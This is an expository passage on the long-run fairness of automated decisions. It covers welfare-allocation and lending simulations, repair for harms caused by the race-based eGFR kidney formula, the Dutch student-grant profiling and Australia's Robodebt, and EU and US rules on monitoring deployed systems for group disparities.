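| | Person doing well | Person doing badly |
|---|---|---|
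| Monthly gain with help | 60 | 50 |
| Monthly loss without help | 4 | 10 |
| Total effect of help | 64 | 60 |

Suppose the office can help one of five people each month. If it chooses the person for whom help has the largest immediate effect, it picks the one doing well. That person's welfare rises, so the office picks the same person the next month, and eventually every month. The other four people's welfare falls until each is losing 10 points a month, while the person helped gains 60. The average change is (60 − 4 × 10) / 5 = 4 points a month.

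If the office always helps whoever is worst off, it gives up 4 points at first. But the help moves around, and everyone's welfare gradually rises until they lose only 4 in a month without help. The average change is then (60 − 4 × 4) / 5 = 8.8 points a month. More generally, the long-run advantage of helping the worst-off first is

share of people not helped each month × (largest loss − smallest loss).

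The result requires everyone to have the same upper and lower limits on gains and losses. It also requires what Wu and colleagues call a survival condition, which means that the office has enough resources to keep everybody from sinking. With equal limits, their condition simplifies to

people helped × smallest gain > people not helped × largest loss.

Here 1 × 50 is more than 4 × 10, so the condition holds. If help added only 8 points for someone doing badly and 15 for someone doing well, no policy could sustain the welfare of all five people. Always helping the worst-off would lower average welfare by 6.4 points a month, because the office would keep helping the people who gain least from it. Concentrating on one person would lower the average by only 5 points, but only that person would prosper. Most people would not call that a success, but Wu and colleagues compare policies only by average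 welfare.

The survival condition is hard to meet when resources are scarce. Wu and colleagues simulated 206 people with starting incomes taken from a US survey. In the main simulation, the office helped one person at a time, so under the simplified condition the smallest gain from help must be more than 205 times the largest loss. It took a few hundred steps for helping the worst-off first to overtake the other approach. If each step were a month, 300 steps would take 25 years, far longer than most governments or evaluations last.

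If better-off people lose more without help than poor people do, helping those who gain most does better in the long run than helping the worst-off, and if everyone loses the same amount, the two approaches do equally well. When Wu and colleagues let the limits differ from person to person, helping the worst-off usually still did better as long as the differences were moderate.

Choosing people by lottery produces the same long-run average as helping the worst-off first. A lottery takes longer to reach that average when the office can help only one person at a time, but the difference shrinks as the office helps more people at once. A lottery needs no information about anyone's welfare, so it is a serious option for an office with poor data. In the example, though, it could leave one unlucky person without help for a long time.

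### The Eutopia lending simulation

Rejected loan applicants often stop applying, but Wu and colleagues' model doesn't let people leave. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending decisions that change both people's wealth and their willingness to apply. The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, based on US income data in which men are better off. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier, and a group applies more often as it becomes wealthier and receives more loans.

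The lender learns by trial and error to maximise

profit − weight × gap between the groups.

The weight rises while the gap is too large and falls once the gap has closed. In one version, the gap is the difference in average wealth, so the constraint is on outcomes. In another, the gap is the difference in approval rates among creditworthy applicants, so the constraint is equal opportunity.

| Lender's rule | Total profit | Final wealth gap | Growth in men's wealth compared with women's |
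|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 million | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Equal opportunity | 7.4 million | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Equal wealth | 4.9 million | 47 | 1.05 times |

The equal-opportunity rule had almost no lasting effect. The lender soon approved creditworthy women and men at similar rates, so the weight on fairness fell to its minimum and the lender went back to pursuing profit. Men had started out wealthier and applied more. By the end they had made four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given period, which had peaked at 5% to 7%, fell to 1.8%. The approval rates stayed equal because they didn't include women who had stopped applying.

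The outcome constraint continued to matter because the wealth gap kept reopening. It also spread loans more widely within each group, and almost everyone received at least one. By contrast, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan under the three versions of equal opportunity that Palit and colleagues tried.

This is good evidence that a lender can satisfy an equal-opportunity rule while the gap between the groups widens. It is weaker evidence that the outcome constraint is a remedy, because that result depends on several features of the simulation. The lender had to use a learning method that anticipates how applicants will respond. With a standard method, the same constraint produced a total profit of only 0.4 million and a wealth gap of 745, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. When the lender aimed to raise the average wealth of the worse-off group instead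 of closing the gap, the final gap was 3,082, much larger than with no fairness rule.

A default never makes a borrower poorer in this simulation, so an extra loan can't hurt the person who receives it. But in Liu and colleagues' lending model, a risky loan leaves the borrower worse off on average. If defaults reduced wealth in Eutopia, lending to nearly everyone would harm some of the people it was meant to help, and the lender would need to give up more profit to close the gap or might be unable to close it.

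Few banks would consider the loss of a third of their profit modest, as Palit and colleagues do. A bank that adopted the rule alone might also lose investors to one that didn't. The rule would be more realistic for a public lender, or if it applied to the whole industry.

### Would these rules work on real people?

All three long-run methods rely on an estimate of how people respond to decisions, and they can fail if that estimate is wrong. In the invented town, the lender approves two-thirds of low scorers in group A because it expects 30% of them to move up. If only 20% do, group A settles at 40% high scorers while group B reaches 50%. The rule was designed to remove the gap, but this 10-point gap is larger than the one expected under equal approval rates. The lender could correct the rule after collecting a few years of records, but Rateike and colleagues' guarantee holds only while people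 keep responding in the same way, and a recession could change how they respond before the groups had settled.

Wu and colleagues suggest small pilot studies. They argue that an office needs to know only the general pattern of gains and losses, which it could also get from surveys that follow people for years. Either method is a reasonable way to check whether poor people lose more than others when they get no help, but is less useful for checking the survival condition, which depends on the smallest gains and largest losses anyone might have. People in the worst trouble are often the hardest to keep in a study, so a pilot could easily overstate the office's ability to support everyone.

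Testing a whole rule raises an ethical problem. Palit and colleagues argue that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would mean using rules one expects to fail, which they consider indefensible and contrary to fair-lending regulations. This is a good reason not to try an obviously harmful rule just to complete a comparison. It is a weaker objection when informed people disagree about which of two rules is better, as they might about holding a lottery or helping the worst-off first. Keeping the present rule also, in a sense, tests a rule on people, though no one is required to record the results.

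None of the three studies tested its rule on real applicants. A field trial would have to randomise whole branches or towns, because people may decide whether to apply after hearing what happened to their neighbours. The lender would need to compensate borrowers harmed by extra defaults and agree in advance when to stop the trial. It would also have to count the people who never apply, perhaps through a yearly survey, because its records would omit them. A three-year trial could show whether women in Eutopia's position really stop applying, but not how wealthy they would be 25 years later.

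## How are people repaid for past unfair decisions?

Correcting a system improves its future decisions but doesn't undo the harm its earlier ones caused. A student who paid an unfair fine still doesn't have that money back, and a patient who joined a queue late is still behind people who joined on time. These people are easy to forget because a monitor that tracks only current decisions will show that the gap in treatment has closed.

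| Form of repair | What the person gets | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Restored priority | An earlier place in a queue | Time already spent ill or waiting |
| Money | A refund, damages or both | Anything money can't buy back |
| Reconsideration | A new decision on the old case | Chances that have since passed |

Reconsideration can fail if the organisation uses data that the original decision affected. Suppose a faulty model refused a woman a business loan in 2023, and her income is lower now because she couldn't expand. If the lender reassesses her on today's income, even a corrected model may refuse her because of the harm the first refusal did. The lender should apply the corrected model to her 2023 file.

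### How a formula delayed kidney transplants

Doctors estimate kidney function with a number called eGFR, calculated from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. An adult on the US transplant list starts to collect waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or lower or when they begin regular dialysis, whichever comes first. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a dead donor.

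For about two decades, the standard formulas also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.159 in one widely used formula and 1.210 in another (HCPLive, *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, 2026). The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues call a misconception in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026).

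Suppose a white patient and a Black patient both have an unadjusted eGFR of 19. The white patient qualifies for waiting time because 19 is below the cutoff of 20. The Black patient's result is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 22, so that patient qualifies only when the unadjusted result drops to 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If kidney function falls by 2 points a year, it takes about 16 months to get from 20 to 17.3. With the larger multiplier, the delay is about 21 months.

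Real patients show the same pattern. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that these patients reached the threshold sooner when the formula left out race.

### Moving the date back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. The ban applied only to future calculations, so Black patients already on the list kept starting dates that the old formula had delayed. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), the board approved a second policy, to correct those dates, on 5 December 2022. It took effect on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had until 3 January 2024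 to review their lists. Other accounts give different dates. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, for example, puts the announcement in December 2023, when the review was nearly over.

The hospital searches a Black candidate's records for the oldest eGFR result that was above 20 with the race multiplier but 20 or lower without it. A doctor signs the application, and OPTN moves the start of the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. Suppose a man started dialysis in March 2021, and a laboratory report from June 2018 gives his eGFR as 22 "if Black" and 19 otherwise. His waiting time now starts in June 2018, two years and nine months earlier.

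The new date can be earlier than the day the patient joined the list. Other candidates who aren't on dialysis can't accrue waiting time before they register, however poor their earlier results. OPTN treats these patients differently because an inflated result could have delayed their referral. This is generous to patients who would have registered late anyway, but hospitals can't identify them.

### Did the credits lead to transplants?

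Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 9 March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The study covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. OPTN had given 21,119 candidates extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0).

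After that, the rate fell slowly, by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month, according to figures in HCPLive, although The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* describes it as levelling off. The rate for other candidates fell equally fast, so the cause was probably something that affected everyone rather than the policy's effect fading.

The study compares the transplant rate after January 2023 with the trend before it, and uses other candidates as a check. The earlier trend covers only a year, because the data starts in January 2022. The ban on race-based formulas came into force halfway through that year, so some of the rise could be a later effect of the ban. Hospitals also took a long time to apply for the credits. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted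 6,103 completed changes by early July 2023, less than a third of the eventual number. Only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had confirmed that they had finished. A sudden jump in January 2023 therefore only roughly describes a policy that hospitals carried out over a year, and the 5.3 isn't a precise measure of what the credits did.

A second analysis found a change in the same direction. Lyden, Miller and colleagues, in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared 14 months before the policy with 14 months after it, adjusting for factors such as age, insurance and diagnosis. The rate of transplants from dead donors rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races.

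It is less clear whether the policy has saved lives. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly" did so, but Lyden and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list were falling for everyone, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. Fourteen months may be too short to see a difference, since most people with a credit were still waiting. By June 2025, 7,484 of the 21,119 people with a credit had received a kidney, and some of them would have received one anyway.

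### Who missed out?

Most Black candidates received no extra time. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received it in the year after the policy began, as Glasgow (2026) reports in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*. Khazanchi also put the share at less than one in three, but the totals in his study give 37%, perhaps because they count a different set of patients.

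A low share doesn't by itself mean the policy failed, since the formula didn't delay everyone. Some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, so they may never have had a test result for the formula to inflate. But Schold found that the share varied between transplant centres. Some centres may have had more eligible patients, and others may have been better at finding old results.

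Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, had to check the records of 274 Black patients. Obayemi and colleagues followed these patients and showed how people drop out during the process.

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result in the centre's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
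| Removed from the list before the check | 26 |
| Died before the check | 9 |

The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average. Some of the 104 might have gained as much if the centre could have seen tests done in emergency departments, family doctors' offices or commercial laboratories. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care also had better access to old results. If so, the policy gives the least help to the patients whom poor care had already harmed most. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide to requesting old records, or requiring centres to document their search.

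OPTN has since adopted something close to the second idea. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (OPTN, 2025), in force since 10 September 2025, requires each hospital to list in writing the sources it will search, record what it found, and tell every candidate whether they qualify. Hospitals had until 11 September 2026 to notify people who had registered since January 2024.

*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing to OPTN's board, describes the dispute that backlog caused. Several OPTN committees objected that contacting past patients would take staff away from other work. The committee in charge decided that patients' understanding of their position outweighed the burden. But it rejected a standard list of sources as too prescriptive, so a hospital can still comply using a short list.

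Credit for extra waiting time cannot help someone who has died or become too ill for surgery. Of the three forms of repair, only money could still reach these patients or their families. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action over Black patients' longer waits. The plaintiffs accuse the United Network for Organ Sharing of encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment. The organisation wants to be dropped from the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores.

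### Who bears the cost?

Refunds come out of a public budget, but crediting someone with extra waiting time pushes other people back in the queue. If a patient with two years of waiting time receives a credit of 1.7 years, they overtake everyone who has waited between 2 and 3.7 years, and each of those people moves down one place.

Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in transplants for other candidates. Their estimate was a drop of 0.6 per 1,000 listings, with an interval from a drop of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. (HCPLive and HealthDay print the 0.6 without a minus sign, but the interval is centred on a drop.) The study had 2.2 times as many other candidates as Black ones. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate had come from the others, their rate should have fallen by about

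5.3 / 2.2 = 2.4 per 1,000 listings.

That is a larger fall than the interval allows. But the policy didn't increase the supply of kidneys, so either the supply was growing for other reasons and hid the fall, or something other than the policy produced part of the 5.3.

Supply grew. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before July 2022 with the two years after, a period that covers both the ban and most of the credits.

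| Recipients | Transplants before | Transplants after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 13,993 | 16,488 | +18% |
| White | 20,998 | 21,843 | +4% |
| Hispanic | 9,695 | 10,903 | +12% |
| Asian | 3,621 | 4,144 | +14% |
| Everyone | 49,296 | 54,621 | +11% |

If Black patients had kept their earlier share of 28.4%, about 980 more of the later transplants would have gone to other people. The two policies don't account for all of that shift, because Black patients also made up slightly more of the new listings, so 980 is a reasonable estimate of the most that other patients gave up. Ebony Boulware, a doctor at Wake Forest University who wasn't involved in Khazanchi's study, wrote that its findings suggest no harm to people of other races. It would be more accurate to say that others gained less than they might have, and that the loss was spread across enough people to be hard to detect.

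Patients who move down the queue did nothing wrong, and some of them may die waiting. But part of their lead existed only because a formula had held other people back. Leaving the queue alone would also have done harm, all of it to Black patients.

### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, looked for students who only pretended to have moved out. It used a risk score to choose whom to check, based on type of education, age and the distance between the student's and parents' addresses. Students it judged to be cheating lost the grant and could be fined. DutchNews' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded* (2024) reports that journalists interviewed 32 lawyers who had represented accused students and revealed in June 2023 that the accused were noticeably often from ethnic minorities. The government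 acknowledged indirect discrimination in March 2024 and apologised, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2024).

In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every financial penalty that resulted from these checks between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 people were due a refund. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the expected cost at €47 million in repayments, about €4,700 each, and €14 million for running the scheme. Running it is therefore expected to cost about €1,400 a person, even though nobody has to establish where each student really lived.

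The first payments, in early 2025, were to total about €200,000, enough to pay some 40 people the average amount. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science told parliament in April 2026 that DUO had begun the wider programme only in September 2025, which was more than two years after the story broke. By April 2026 the government was also planning damages of up to €2,000 per person for the discrimination itself. If all 10,000 people received the full amount, that would add €20 million.

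### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected far more people. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and the government would demand that she repay benefits.

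In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and returned the money, with refunds starting in July 2020. It also agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action. This came to less than A$300 per person and was roughly in place of interest. In September 2025, after a royal commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

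| | Dutch student grants | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People due refunds | About 10,000 | About 381,000 |
| Money to be returned | €47 million | A$751 million |
| Average refund | €4,700 | About A$2,000 |
| Further compensation | Up to €2,000 each | A$112 million, then A$475 million |
| How the agency found people | Its own records of penalties | Its own records of debts |
| First unfair decisions | 2012 | 2015 |
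| Start of general refunds | September 2025 | July 2020 |

Both agencies could find the people they owed because they had recorded each penalty or debt. Neither needed to know anyone's ethnicity, because they repaid everyone their faulty process had penalised. The US tax authority would find it much harder to compensate Black taxpayers for excess audits, because it doesn't record race and can't tell which audits a fairer system would have avoided.

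### Repaying everyone or asking for proof

The Dutch scheme also refunds students who actually lived with their parents. Boomsma (2026) argues in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, a Dutch parliamentary motion on the planned damages, that compensation is appropriate when people have been wrongly labelled as fraudsters. On that view, a student who broke the rule should not receive €2,000 in damages.

Requiring proof would avoid refunding students who broke the rules, but it would also deny refunds to innocent students who can't prove where they lived. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 students had followed the rules. Refunding everyone would send 4,000 × €4,700 = €18.8 million to students who hadn't. If the government instead required proof and half of the 6,000 could provide it, the government would keep 3,000 × €4,700 = €14.1 million that belongs to innocent students. If only a third could, it would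 keep €18.8 million, the same amount that refunding everyone would send to students who broke the rules. A low success rate is likely because students would have to prove where they lived in 2013. The government would also have to pay for the hearings.

Keeping an innocent person's money is also a worse error than paying an undeserved refund, because it continues the original wrong, while the refund mostly costs taxpayers a little each. Another reason not to demand proof is that Robodebt did much of its harm by making people find years-old payslips to disprove a debt, and requiring the same payslips for a refund would have put them through it again.

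There is also a legal argument for repaying everyone. The Dutch government reversed the penalties because DUO had based them on unlawfully obtained information, which is true whether or not the student cheated. This is a stronger argument for refunds than for damages, which are meant to make up for harm. Even so, a guilty student can say that DUO was less likely to check an equally guilty student with a different background. An innocent student whom DUO checked and cleared suffered the same discrimination but has no penalty to get back. Everyone the profile singled out should therefore receive damages for discrimination, but only those falsely accused should receive damages for the accusation.

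Requiring individual proof makes more sense when the good is scarce. OPTN could have credited every Black candidate with 1.7 years of waiting time, which would have helped the 104 patients in Chicago without old test results. But it would also have moved people whom the formula had never delayed ahead of others who were just as ill, so the burden of correcting the mistake would have fallen on those patients rather than on taxpayers. Individual proof is the better rule for kidneys, provided that the hospital, not the patient, has to search for the evidence. If a laboratory confirms that it tested someone but has lost the result, OPTN could grant a cautious credit, such as 0.9 years, which three-quarters of successful candidates received or exceeded.

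Repair is expensive enough to affect the choice of system. A Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism has advised the government to stop profiling people with data and to check either everyone or a random sample, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). One of the commission's reasons is that this reduces the risk of high repair costs. DUO is nevertheless building a new system to detect misuse of the grant, and the education minister has promised an independent check before it starts.

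## What does the law require after deployment?

The Dutch and Australian governments repaid people because their agencies had acted unlawfully, but years passed before anyone established this. A law could shorten that delay by making organisations measure who gains and who loses while a system is running. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal discrimination law expressly requires anyone to track long-run outcomes by group. A few narrower rules require organisations to compare the decisions that different groups receive.

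### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, education and the courts. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a welfare office buys a model, the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer. Amsterdam would have been both, because it developed the system it used.

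Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. These include examining the data used to build and test the system for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also limit the risk of biased feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

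These duties arguably already imply group comparisons, since a provider can hardly know whether its system has become biased without them. But the Act sets no fairness measure, sample size or period. A provider might monitor overall accuracy and complaints and consider that enough. It may also never learn who repaid, because the lender has that information. Deployers need to keep the system's logs for only six months unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer, and many loans default later than that.

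The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made the template binding, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes it voluntary. The Commission could still recommend tracking outcomes by group, but providers could choose another method.

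### Permission to use sensitive data

EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary. It mentions feedback loops as a particular concern, but it expressly creates no duty for these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

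An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must control access, record why it needed the data, and keep the data from other parties. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards protect people from misuse, but they make long-run measurement harder. A lender that corrects an ethnic gap in 2028 and then deletes the ethnicity data can't check in 2031 whether the gap has returned without collecting the data again. The ban on sharing also stops a deployer from simply sending applicants' ethnicity to the vendor. Sex, age and nationality are not in the restricted category, so Amsterdam didn't need this permission to compare women with men, or Dutch with non-Dutch applicants.

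### When the EU rules apply

The amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The wider permission to use sensitive data takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
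| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments did not postpone the monitoring article, but they postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the article has little practical effect yet. Private systems already in use on 2 December 2027, such as a lender's model, may remain exempt for much longer, because the Act's high-risk duties apply to them only after a significant change to their design. This gives lenders a reason to keep an old model even if a newer one would be fairer.

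Separate EU equality laws already prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. The Dutch government acknowledged this kind of discrimination in its checks on student grants. But enforcement mostly starts with a complaint, and a student who sees only their own case may have no reason to suspect a pattern.

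### Disparate impact in the United States

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact when it affects a protected group unequally, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, so it is legal only if business necessity justifies it. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

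Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. It picks 60 of 200 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants. A lawsuit would have three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice, here the model, caused the disparity. If they can show that the parts of a hiring process cannot be separated for analysis, they may challenge the process as a whole.
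2. The employer must then prove that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if it succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying a less unequal alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that it refuses to adopt.

For the first step, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb since 1978:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate.

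A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of disparate impact. The employer interviews 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, so the ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

The ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead. If an employer picks 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group. If it picks 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is higher, at 0.84, even though chance could hardly explain the difference. Checking each hiring stage separately can also miss small gaps that compound. If a group's ratio is 0.85 at each of three stages, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85³ ≈ 0.61.

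The ratio also depends on whether one counts the benefit or the burden. In the tax data, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants of the low earners' credit and 1.04% of other claimants. The shares it did not audit were 97.00% and 98.96%, a ratio of 0.98. A test designed for hiring would therefore show almost no disparity, despite the nearly threefold difference in audit rates.

### The federal retreat

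In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since changed the rules on lending, employment and federally funded programmes.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old wording, known as the effects test, dated from 1977. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), dates the new rule to 22 April 2026, in force from 21 July, and considers it unclear whether courts will agree with it. The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike some other discrimination laws, contains no language providing for disparate-impact liability, as WBK explains in *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The National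 Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, the courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second suit over the rule. The CFPB had stopped looking for disparate impact before the rule took effect (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), so a court victory would not by itself make the agency investigate.

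In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced its enforcement plan and warned of biases in AI hiring tools. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact was unconstitutional. The office wants to treat unequal effects as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate rather than as a wrong in themselves.

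That would make all three steps harder for applicants. They would have to show that a specific practice, not wider social conditions, caused the gap. The employer would need to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would be presumed relevant to the job, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Any alternative would have to be equally effective, taking into account its cost and ease of use. An employer could therefore keep a cheap screening model that produces unequal outcomes, even if a slightly more expensive one would narrow the gap.

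The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* calls this ironic, because employers can use the same figures to defend themselves. In October, the agency voted to rescind its guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

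The retreat may matter most in programmes that receive federal money, such as many schools, hospitals and welfare offices. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for the programmes it funds. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private people can't sue to enforce such rules, so federal agencies were the main enforcers.

### What remains enforceable

The Office of Legal Counsel cannot change Title VII. Its opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over proceed with a nationwide age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants.

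States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that Earnest had failed to test the model for this. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers, whatever its purpose.

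Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for routine supervision. A rejected applicant knows the result of one application, but the evidence is in the records of thousands of others. An agency can demand those records before anyone complains. A private plaintiff usually has to file a costly lawsuit to get them, and may not know that a model made the decision.

### New York's audits and Colorado's tests

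New York City and Colorado have tried to make organisations produce the numbers themselves. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no passing score, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.67.

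Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. That discretion is a serious weakness, because outsiders can't distinguish an employer with no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

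New York City has done little to find out whether companies comply. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants can't see how employers screened them.

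Colorado's rules for insurers are designed to be stricter. A 2021 law forbids insurers from using outside data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. The insurance regulator's governance rule requires companies to document how they test for such discrimination and what they do about problems. The rule has applied to life insurers since November 2023 and to car and health insurers since October 2025.

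A draft rule from September 2023 set out the tests for life insurance. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, much as in the tax study, then compare approval rates and prices after adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. An insurer that found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would have to find out which variables caused it. The draft was still not binding when the regulator extended the governance rule in October 2025.

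| | New York City hiring audits | Colorado's draft life insurance test |
|---|---|---|
| What is compared | Selection rates or scores | Approval rates and prices |
| Source of race data | Applicants' own answers | Estimates from names and addresses |
| Result that requires action | None | A significant gap of 5 points or 5% |
| Who sees the results | The public | The regulator |

If an insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of similar Black applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.93. That passes the four-fifths rule, but the 6-point gap would trigger Colorado's further tests. Colorado's design is better because it requires someone to investigate the result, though publishing the result, as New York does, would help outsiders check the work. Neither rule covers later outcomes, such as whether the people hired keep their jobs or whether insurers pay families' claims.

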